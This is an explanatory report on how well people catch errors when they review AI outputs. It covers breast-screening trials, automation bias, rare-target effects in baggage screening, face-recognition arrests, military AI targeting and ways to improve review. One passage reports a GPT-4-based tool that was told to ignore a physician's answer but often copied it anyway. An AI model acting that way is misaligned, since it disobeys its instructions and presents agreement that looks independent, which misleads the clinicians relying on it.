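According to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, the AI, a commercial product called Transpara, scores suspicious areas in each image and converts the highest score into an overall risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of scans get each score. In the trial, one radiologist read each scan scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan scored 10. The radiologists saw the risk score, and for scores of 8 to 10 they also saw marks on suspicious areas.

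If a tenth of scans have two readers and the rest have one, 100 scans need 110 readings instead of 200, a saving of 45%. The actual saving was 44%.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* reported the final results in January 2026. The main measure was interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next screening. The counts below are from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

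| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI support did not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met that aim. The 12% reduction in interval cancers that ecancer reports could easily be due to chance. The AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 compared with 89) or large (38 compared with 48), but the researchers presented these figures only as description.

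The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years. Finding them early could save lives if they would have grown, but some might never have caused harm, and treating those women would be a drawback of the system. As Sánchez points out, the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor overdiagnosis.

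MASAI shows that one radiologist with AI can replace two for about 90% of scans. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial does not show that screening can do without them. The AI both chose which scans needed a second reader and marked suspicious areas, and the trial cannot separate the effects of the two. It used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

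*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* gives an idea of how many cancers would be missed if nobody read the low-risk scans. It covered 13,896 past examinations, including 949 cancers that radiologists had found at screening. About 54% of the examinations had AI scores of 1 to 5, and they contained 15 of the 949 cancers (1.6%). Leaving those scans to the AI would have removed over half of the reading but missed those 15 cancers. The examinations with a score of 1 made up 22% of the total and contained three of the cancers. AI support might find enough additional cancers in the remaining scans to make up for the missed ones, but MASAI did not test that combination.

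### When a human check lowers accuracy

Skipping a check saves time, and it may also keep the reviewer from making the decision worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the human-AI combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

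Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. The result depended on whether the people or the AI did better alone.

| | Combination compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| People were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than people | −0.54 |

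In one set of experiments, an AI recognised fake hotel reviews 73% of the time and people 55%, but people using the AI reached only 69%. When the task was classifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 81%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

The comparison puts human review at a disadvantage because it assumes that the hospital already knows whether the AI or the doctor is better. A hospital that guesses wrong could do worse than one that uses both. The experiments also include crowdworkers and students, not just doctors. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance. On average, these combinations did better than either alone (g = 0.22), but the estimate is too uncertain to show that dividing the work is the solution.

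*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported a trial in which fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their scores, although the model alone scored far higher than they did. The transcripts show that the physicians with access consulted the model, so they must have failed to use much of its ability.

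The model had some advantages over the physicians. The researchers had refined the instructions they gave it, while the physicians wrote their own. The score also rewarded listing evidence for and against each diagnosis, which a model can do at length in seconds but a physician short of time might not. The model scored 16 percentage points higher than unaided physicians, but the confidence interval ran from 2 to 30 points, and the model's score came from three runs on the same six cases. The trial shows that doctors do not necessarily benefit from access to a model that diagnoses better than they do, but it is only weak evidence that hospitals should remove the doctor.

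Newer systems have strengthened part of the case for skipping the human check. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, published in March 2026, compared an AI with human readers on mammograms from 115,973 women. The AI alone would have found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first reader, but it would also have recalled 6.5% of women, compared with the first reader's 5.5%.

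Whether the AI or the clinician is more accurate can also change during a single case. In *DoC* (2026), an emergency clinician and an AI system that chose when to commit to a diagnosis each read 60 transcripts of emergency encounters a little at a time. After 30% of the conversation, the system was right in 70.0% of cases and the clinician in 61.7%. By the end, the clinician was right in 90.0% and the system in 80.0%. The language models Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol also outperformed the clinician early on. The study had only one clinician, so the size of these differences means little, but the pattern suggests that AI might be more useful for early warnings than for final diagnoses.

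Other work suggests keeping the reviewer and improving the conditions for review. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed Vaccaro's studies and found somewhat better combined results when participants learned whether their answers had been right. Explanations were associated with better combined results when participants had this feedback, and worse results without it. The experiments did not vary feedback directly, so other differences between them could explain the pattern.

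Evidence from working clinics is mixed. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study of a language model in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 visits, and 67 of these reached the final notes, which implies that clinicians kept about 42% of them out. In a later trial with 9,691 patients, access to the model did not significantly change how often treatment failed within 14 days. The trial compared care with and without the model, so it did not test the model working without clinicians.

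None of these newer studies compared a current model acting alone with doctors confirming the same model's decisions. Vaccaro's results suggest that confirmation will become harder to justify on accuracy alone as models become more accurate than doctors, but those results come from experiments with older AI.

### Systems that act without a doctor's confirmation

A few clinical systems already make some decisions alone, within narrow limits.

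| System | What it can do without a doctor's confirmation | What still goes to a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye screening | Tell a patient to return for another test in a year | Patients with signs of disease, and images too poor to assess |
| Reporting of normal chest X-rays | Issue a final report that the X-ray is normal | Every X-ray that the system does not confidently clear |
| Utah prescription renewals, in the planned later phases | Renew an existing prescription for a listed drug | Review after the renewal, at first of every case and later of a sample |

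In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous system for diabetic eye screening, for adults with diabetes who have no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. In the trial of 900 people, according to Sánchez, it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. It therefore missed about one in eight patients with the disease. Since diabetic retinopathy usually progresses slowly, another test a year later may detect a missed case, although the system could repeat its mistake. A false alarm leads to an examination by a specialist, so a doctor still sees the patient before any treatment.

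Chest X-rays leave less room for error, because doctors often order them for patients who already have symptoms, and a normal report may end the search for a cause. Oxipit's ChestLink, which gained European certification in 2022, reports an X-ray only when its confidence that the image is normal passes a threshold, and leaves the rest to radiologists. This saves work safely only if many patients have normal X-rays and the system very rarely reports an abnormal one as normal.

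The Utah pilot is at an earlier stage, and its published agreement rate does not show how well renewals would go without physicians. Limiting the system to renewals removes some of the risk because a clinician has already chosen the drug, but the patient may since have become pregnant or developed kidney disease, for example. If the system does not ask about such a change or find it in the record, it could renew an unsuitable drug with high confidence.

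### What remains for the doctor

Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, two physicians who worked on Goh's trial, argue that doctors will still be needed as AI becomes more accurate. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises their *Annals of Internal Medicine* commentary. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks. But choosing a treatment means deciding which risks a particular patient should take, and there is often no single correct answer. Patients may have several illnesses, difficult social circumstances or goals that the trials behind a guideline did not measure. A doctor may therefore have good reason to depart from the standard recommendation, and someone must be accountable for that choice.

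They also argue that people who must answer for the result weigh the options differently from a system "with nothing to lose". That is plausible, but accountability may not make someone a better reviewer. In Johnson's experiment, online workers facing higher stakes took longer but were no more accurate. Fear of blame might also lead a doctor to order unnecessary tests. And if an AI reads a scan more accurately than the doctor, the patient doesn't benefit from the doctor's willingness to take responsibility for wrongly overruling it.

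Parsons and Rodman add that a clinician owns a decision only if they still reason about it. A physician who approves hundreds of prescription renewals without reading them does not meet that condition, even if their name is on every one.

Their argument is strongest for decisions that depend on what the patient wants. Suppose the eye-screening system correctly finds retinopathy in a man with advanced dementia who becomes distressed whenever anyone touches his face. A doctor adds little by confirming the diagnosis. But the doctor and the man's family still have to decide whether he should have repeated injections in his eye, and a more accurate reading of the retina would not settle that.

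## What does evidence from security work add?

A security officer who confirms a machine's warning does much the same job as a doctor who confirms an AI's label. Both must find the few cases where the machine is wrong, often in a hurry. Security work adds two kinds of evidence. Psychologists have spent two decades studying how people search for things that are rarely present, and many airports routinely measure how many threats their screeners catch.

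### Why people miss rare targets

In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people looked for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that they missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Rarity can make people miss a threat in two ways. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner, so they may never look at the part of the bag that holds a gun. They also want stronger evidence before they call something a threat, so they may look at the gun and dismiss it.

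Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (Hedges' g = 1.80), but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change significantly (g = 0.13). Similar reluctance cut the weaker reviewer's catch rate from 40% to 24% in the earlier example. This reluctance is a problem at an airport, where missing a bomb does far more harm than searching a bag unnecessarily. The true increase in reluctance may be smaller than 1.80, because small studies tended to report the largest increases, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

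Professional training does not seem to remove the effect. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals, or between baggage and medical images. Feedback after every image made the shift larger, perhaps because people learn how rare targets are when they are repeatedly told there was nothing to find. Airports and hospitals seldom give such immediate feedback, so the problem may be smaller in practice than in many laboratory studies.

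The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise because players had little practice with them. A doctor who reliably corrects an AI system's common mistakes could similarly overlook one that it makes once a year.

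### What an automated aid does to the search

Some airports use software that marks possible explosives in X-ray images of cabin bags. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* reports that airports have also been testing similar software to detect guns and knives.

Threats are more common among the bags an aid like this flags than among those it doesn't. In the invented example below, ten of 10,000 bags contain a threat. The software flags 90% of the bags with threats and 5% of the harmless ones.

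| | Bags | Threats | Chance that a bag contains a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bags | 10,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Flagged by the software | 509 | 9 | About 1 in 57 |
| Not flagged | 9,491 | 1 | About 1 in 9,500 |

A screener who checks the unflagged bags is now looking for threats more than nine times as rare as before. The rare-target effect should make the screener more likely to miss a threat that the software missed. An observer could not tell this apart from automation bias, because the screener may be trusting the software too much or may have learned from experience that unflagged bags are almost always harmless.

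Experiments with mammograms have combined rare targets with automated aids. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) reports that such aids help people find cancers when correct, but lead to more misses and false alarms when wrong.

Whether people make their own judgment before seeing the aid's output can matter. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared people who saw the aid's marks immediately with people who searched the mammogram first. Those who searched first missed fewer cancers overall and raised no more false alarms. In the heart-sound experiment, though, judging first did not help. One possible reason is that marks on an image draw the eye away from the rest of it, and searching first protects against this, whereas a label on a sound recording doesn't have that effect.

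In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, strong warnings about the detection aid's failures reduced false alarms but did not reduce misses when cancers were rare. A warning gives people a reason to doubt a mark on the screen, but it may not make them search longer where there is no mark.

Analysts who defend computer networks probably face the same difficulty. Software ranks their alerts by apparent danger, so an attack ranked low will sit among thousands of harmless alerts, where analysts have the least reason to look closely. If the maze experiments are a guide, an explanation should help when it points to something the analyst can check in seconds, such as a login from an unfamiliar country, and help much less when it only lists scores. Studies using baggage images and mazes cannot show how large these effects are among working analysts.

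### Putting false weapons into real bags

Many countries require airports to use threat image projection, which adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag. When the screener reports the threat, the system immediately reveals that the threat was not real. Airports use the results to train screeners and measure their performance. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

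The false threats may also make screeners better at finding real ones. If one bag in a million contains a bomb and the system adds a false threat to one bag in 50, the screener sees a threat in 2% of bags instead of almost none.

Becker and colleagues tested the idea on 102 students, who looked for a letter T among misshapen Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained one and showed them where it was. A single block of extra displays, half of them with a T, worked about as well. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, and students searched slightly longer before deciding there was no T (3.0 seconds on average, compared with 2.8).

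When students had to look for either a T or an O, the extra displays helped them more with whichever letter appeared more often in those displays. Eye tracking suggested that the extra displays drew students' gaze towards similar shapes and did not make them inspect more of the display. An airport that projects mostly guns may therefore do little to help its screeners find an unusual bomb. Similarly, a hospital that seeded AI drafts with wrong doses might not make its doctors any better at noticing a missing allergy.

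These results are compatible with the finding that feedback makes people more reluctant to report rare targets. Feedback on every image teaches people that targets are rare, whereas projected threats make them seem common. Becker and colleagues' last experiment suggests that students improved because targets seemed more frequent, not because of the feedback itself.

Inserting known targets has not always been worthwhile. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the rare-target effect, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more. The bursts also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding known targets to a screening task was no more sensitive than having two people do the screening.

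Projected threats are also an imperfect measure of a screener's performance. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) note in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that the images sometimes look unrealistic. A screener who learns to recognise the fakes will score better than they would with real bombs. The score also measures how well a screener finds threats, not how well they correct the software. To measure how often screeners catch threats the software misses, an airport would have to project threats that the software fails to flag.

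### Checking a face that the software has chosen

The Australian Passport Office uses face recognition to look for people who apply for a passport under a false identity. The software compares each new photograph with those on file and lists the closest matches, as *Improving face identification with specialist teams* describes. An officer then checks whether anyone on the list is the applicant.

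*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) reports that participants tested on this task made errors on more than 50% of adult faces and more than 60% of children's. Trained officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students.

The software makes the officer's job harder because it searches a huge collection for the faces most like the applicant's, so even the wrong candidates resemble the applicant. Comparing two ordinary photographs is easier, but people still have error rates of up to 20% under good conditions, according to *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, and do worse under time pressure.

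Experience also helps less here than it did for the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) found that when passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them, they accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. Some officers were very accurate, but accuracy was unrelated to years in the job or amount of training. Perhaps officers rarely learn from their mistakes because they seldom find out when they have let a fraudster through.

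Police searches carry a further risk because the person police are looking for may not be in the database. If software compares a photograph of a thief with 10 million driving-licence photographs and wrongly matches one in every million, it will return about ten innocent people. Even if it also finds the thief, each of the 11 matches has only a 9% chance of being the thief. All 11 look like the thief, so an officer learns very little by confirming the resemblance.

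Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches, after face-recognition software matched an image from a shop's surveillance video with his driving-licence photograph. A security contractor who had watched the video, but had not seen the theft in person, had also picked Williams out of a set of photographs. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody. In 2023 the same force arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking, again after a face-recognition match and a photo line-up. Prosecutors later dropped both cases.

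In both cases, someone besides the software identified the suspect, so the police had a kind of human confirmation. But a line-up after a face search mostly repeats the same test, because the software has already chosen a person who resembles the culprit. Evidence of where Williams was on the day of the theft would have been a better check. EU law requires two people to verify some biometric matches, but the second person adds less if both only compare the same two faces.

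### Friend or enemy?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify military aircraft. Participants learned which features distinguished their own country's planes from an enemy's, and practised on five pictures. They then had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten partly hidden planes. After most answers, they saw advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

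People changed their answers 23% of the time after receiving advice. Those with a little knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice, with an estimated chance of 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, while those who know more learn its limits.

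The experiment is a weak test of whether people catch AI errors. Participants who changed their answer could have been making a mistake or correcting one, and the main figures do not separate the two. Participants also got only 53% of the practice pictures right, when guessing would have scored about 50%. Accepting advice from a well-tested system is sensible for someone who can't tell the planes apart.

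A follow-up with future army officers gives more useful results. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. When the AI was wrong about one of the easier pictures, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of changing their answer to follow it, versus 18.2% for the comparison group. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when it was still in testing, a difference that hardly affected the comparison group.

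Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training in AI may explain the difference. The cadets were also much better at recognising planes, with 77% of practice pictures right compared with 52%. The estimates adjust for practice scores, but five pictures are a crude measure of skill. Skill may therefore still explain some of the difference, because a person who can see that a plane is friendly can reject advice that it is hostile without training in AI.

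The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This probably overstates how often they wrongly overrode the AI, because the paper counts anyone who kept their answer after correct advice as having rejected it, seemingly even if that answer was already right. The cadets judged about 520 easier pictures with AI advice, and the analysis covers 516 of them. An analysis of only the trials in which the AI disagreed with the cadet should have covered far fewer.

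Real accidents have involved both kinds of mistake. In 2003, errors in the automated identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that established practice favoured the automated settings. In 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

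### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war with Iran, a missile hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026). Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that it killed about 120 children.

US forces were using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir. Press reports citing US officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026).

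The Pentagon had not published the findings of its investigation into the Iran school strike by 26 November, according to Newsweek. The investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. US lawmakers demanded the results in July, according to Stewart and Ali (2026), *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In September, Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike on Minab* (2026) gave an account of the findings, citing officials involved in the investigation. Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, a party to the war, so its account needs confirmation from another source.

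Until the findings are public, outsiders cannot tell whether an AI system proposed the school as a target, what the person who approved the strike could see, or how long that person had to decide. The causes named in the press would call for different remedies. If the intelligence was out of date, a careful reviewer who checked the target against the same records would have found no discrepancy, and only newer evidence, such as a recent satellite image, could have exposed the mistake. If someone gave a warning that others ignored, that person noticed the problem but could not stop the strike. Of these causes, only over-reliance on AI would be automation bias, and more than one may have contributed.

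Speed may have mattered as well. Kahn and colleagues report that Maven gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Newsweek reports that the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or at least one every 86 seconds on average. People could have had longer than 86 seconds to check each target, because many teams could work at once and planners may have prepared some targets long before the war. Even so, an army striking at that rate would need to do a great deal of checking to examine each target afresh.

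### How far the findings apply to hospitals

Breast screening is the closest clinical match to baggage screening. North American programmes find about three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Experiments have found the rare-target effect in radiologists as well as airport screeners. Hospitals should therefore expect this effect when a radiologist reads scans that an AI has marked as low-risk.

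It is less clear how the effect applies to AI-written text. In the notes that Asgari and colleagues studied, major hallucinations were fairly common per note but very rare per sentence. A doctor who judges each note as a whole may expect to find mistakes, while one who reads line by line may come to expect almost none. The baggage experiments cannot show which expectation determines how carefully the doctor reads.

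Time pressure varies more within security work and within medicine than between the two fields. An airport screener with a queue of passengers has seconds for each bag, and a radiologist with a long list of scans is similarly rushed. A detective with a face-recognition match and a doctor who suspects a slow-growing disease can usually spend days looking for other evidence. The wrongful arrests show that people do not always use that time.

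Hospitals have a better chance than airports of learning about real mistakes. A screener who misses a knife will probably never find out, which is one reason airports need fake ones. A missed cancer is often discovered later, and a biopsy can reveal a false alarm within days. But this helps the reviewer only if the hospital identifies who approved the AI's output and tells them the result.

The greatest difference between medical and military review is who each kind of mistake harms. In medicine, accepting a wrong output and overriding a correct one usually harm the same patient, so the doctor can weigh the two risks on that patient's behalf. In war, wrongly approving a target kills people on the other side, while wrongly rejecting one may endanger people on the reviewer's own side. Doctors and military reviewers could be equally good at spotting errors and still differ greatly in how readily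 they object. A hospital can therefore learn from military experience how people come to trust a machine, but not how suspicious its own doctors should be.

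## What raises the catch rate, and how can a hospital measure it?

To catch an error, a reviewer has to work out that the AI is wrong and then stick to that judgement. Many remedies for automation bias help only with the second step. In the lung pathology trial, if pathologists had never given up a correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong, the catch rate would have risen only from 22% to about 32%. To catch the rest, they would have needed better evidence or more skill.

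### Warnings about doubtful advice

One remedy is to tell the reviewer which outputs to doubt. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial posted in June 2026. They asked 72 physicians, all trained in using language models, to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. The physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, but the researchers had planted serious errors in those for three of the patients.

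The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic-light rating for each case. In the registered plan, Qazi and colleagues had three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rate their confidence in each recommendation. The light was red if the models' average confidence fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if all three were 100% confident, and orange in between.

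The physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score covers all six patients, so if the whole benefit came from the three with flawed recommendations, the gain on those three was about 15 points. The score also includes credit for listing evidence and choosing sensible next steps, so it is not a catch rate. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure.

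Planted errors probably make the traffic light look better than it would be in a hospital. The researchers altered ChatGPT's advice, and GPT-5.1 then helped rate the altered version, which it had no particular tendency to accept. In practice, it would be rating its own mistakes. The other two models may also make some of the same mistakes, since misleading symptoms can lead several models to the same wrong answer.

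Averaging can also hide disagreement. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80%, and two models rate their confidence in a wrong diagnosis at 95% while a third rates it at 55%. The average is about 82%, so the light is orange despite the third model's low rating. A light based on the lowest rating would turn red, but it would also raise more false alarms.

A warning light may lower the catch rate for errors it fails to mark. For example, reviewers who catch 40% of errors without a light might catch 70% of the errors it marks red but only 20% of the others, because seeing no red light reassures them.

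| | Light marks 30 of 50 errors | Light marks 10 of 50 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Marked errors caught | 21 | 7 |
| Unmarked errors caught | 4 | 8 |
| Catch rate | 50% | 30% |

At these rates, the light is useful only if it marks more than 40% of the errors. Before relying on a warning system, a hospital should therefore test it on real mistakes its AI has made.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

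The evidence for cognitive forcing is mixed. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that it can reduce over-reliance on AI, and Kunar found that people missed fewer cancers if they searched a mammogram before seeing the software's marks. But making a judgment before seeing the AI's did not help in the heart-sound experiment, and the radiologists in Pesapane's study accepted about a third of the wrong suggestions whether they saw them before or after their own reading.

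*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) compared the two orders with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Twenty-seven saw the AI's analysis first. The other 43 gave their own answers first, pasted them into the system with the case, and could then revise them. The software also produced a summary of where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis.

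Physicians averaged 75% before seeing any AI output, 82% when it came second and 85% when it came first. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

The trial does not show that seeing the AI first is safer. The AI alone averaged 87%, so a physician could score well by deferring to it, and the researchers planted no errors. In the AI-second group, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8% after the physician saw the AI's analysis. Only the falls matter for the catch rate, and they can't be measured in the AI-first group because its physicians gave no answers before seeing the AI's analysis.

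Having the physician judge first also had an unexpected drawback: the AI sometimes copied the physician. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the physician went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Everett and colleagues had instructed the model to ignore the physician's answer, but it did not always do so. A physician who is wrong could mistake the AI's agreement for an independent second opinion. Software can avoid this problem by completing its analysis before it receives the physician's answer.

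Several differences could explain why judging first helps in some experiments and not in others. One is that marks on an image draw attention to particular places, while a label on a recording does not. Another is that the physicians in Everett's study received reasons for each disagreement, while the heart-sound participants saw only a label that contradicted their own.

What reviewers believe about the AI's accuracy may matter even more. Suppose a doctor who is right 80% of the time disagrees with an AI about whether a heart sound is normal, and the two make their mistakes independently. One of them must be right. If the AI is right 96% of the time, the chance that it is the doctor is only 14%:

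(0.80 × 0.04) / (0.80 × 0.04 + 0.20 × 0.96) = 0.14

If the AI's accuracy has fallen to 60%, the chance that the reviewer is right when the two disagree is 73%. Schlicker's participants were told that the AI was 96% accurate, so it was reasonable for them to give way, although the figure was false. Asking reviewers to judge a case before seeing the AI's answer will do little if they have good reason to think that every disagreement is their own mistake.

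Showing the AI's answer second also takes more time. Everett's AI-second group took 57 seconds longer per case on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. After the researchers excluded six people who had not followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant.

### Making the check quicker

NYU Langone's AI tool links each fact in a draft to its source. Judging by the maze and factory experiments, these links should help, because following a link takes much less effort than searching the record, but their effect on the catch rate is unknown. According to Becker's Hospital Review, NYU next planned a randomized trial to compare note quality and time spent on notes between clinicians with and without the AI tool. Measuring what the links add would require a different trial, in which all clinicians had AI drafts but only some had links.

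Links should help most with invented facts and misread shorthand. If a draft expands "BS normal" to "bowel sounds normal", the link takes the doctor to the original abbreviation and perhaps to the lung examination around it, which would suggest that "BS" meant breath sounds. A link can't reveal an omission, because a draft that leaves out a penicillin allergy has no sentence about it to link from. The software could mark the parts of the record that the draft did not use, although most of them would be irrelevant.

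For images, software can retrieve past cases for comparison. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) tested this in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* with 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each read 12 chest X-rays and chose from 14 possible findings. The AI's diagnosis was right for two-thirds of the X-rays. Some X-rays came with four other images in which physicians had confirmed the diagnosis the AI was suggesting.

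| What the physician saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| AI diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| AI diagnosis and similar cases | 69% | 27% |

The similar cases may have helped physicians accept correct diagnoses, but they did nothing for the catch rate. Wrong advice did no measurable harm either, because physicians without AI did just as badly on the same X-rays. These were simply hard images, so nothing that merely protected the physicians' own judgement could have helped much. (The estimates for wrong advice are also imprecise. The 27% with similar cases could be anywhere from 12% to 43%.)

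The choice of images may be part of the problem. If the AI mistakes fluid around a lung for a collapsed lung, the software retrieves four images of collapsed lungs. To see that the diagnosis is wrong, the physician also needs images of fluid around a lung. A version that retrieved examples of the two most likely diagnoses would let the physician compare the patient's image with both, and is worth testing separately.

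### A second reviewer

A second reviewer can catch errors that the first one misses, but can also override more correct outputs. The result depends on who can change the output. The table below assumes that two reviewers, each as accurate as the weaker reviewer, independently check 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are wrong. Each catches 40% of the wrong outputs and overrides 3% of the correct ones.

| Rule | Catch rate | Wrong outputs corrected | Correct outputs spoiled |
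|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40% | 20 | 28.5 |
| Two reviewers, either can change the output | 64% | 32 | 56 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to change it | 16% | 8 | 1 |

If acting on a wrong AI output and overriding a correct one are equally harmful, requiring both reviewers to agree on an override is the only one of the three rules that reduces errors. If acting on a wrong output is ten times as harmful, letting either reviewer override the AI is best. A hospital could also send disagreements to a senior colleague, which would keep most of the higher catch rate if the colleague can usually tell who is right.

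Real reviewers are not independent. Two pathologists often find the same slide difficult, and a second reviewer who sees that a colleague has already approved an output may check it less carefully. The second reviewer should therefore work without seeing the first one's decision. A reviewer with different skills or information may also catch more errors than another person with the same training. A pharmacist, for example, may notice a drug interaction that two surgeons missed.

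### Withholding doubtful advice

If reviewers follow wrong advice, a hospital could withhold the advice most likely to be wrong. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* proposes using a second model to decide which predictions clinicians should see, and reports that this can improve the combined performance of people and AI. Its tests used past emergency triage data and simulated clinicians, so they could not show how real clinicians react when an expected prediction is missing.

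Jabbour's later trial is the better guide because it tested real clinicians. It suggests that withholding advice prevents some commission errors but may not prevent omission errors.

### Training, feedback and workload

Physicians trained in language models were still susceptible to wrong advice in the earlier trial by Qazi and colleagues, and trained physicians in the nudge trial still scored better with cues. Neither trial had an untrained group, so neither can show whether training helps.

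Practice with feedback seems more promising than lectures on automation bias, because people checked much better in Shaw and Nave's puzzles when they received both money and immediate feedback. A hospital could give reviewers practice on past cases that include the AI's real errors and tell them after each case whether they were right.

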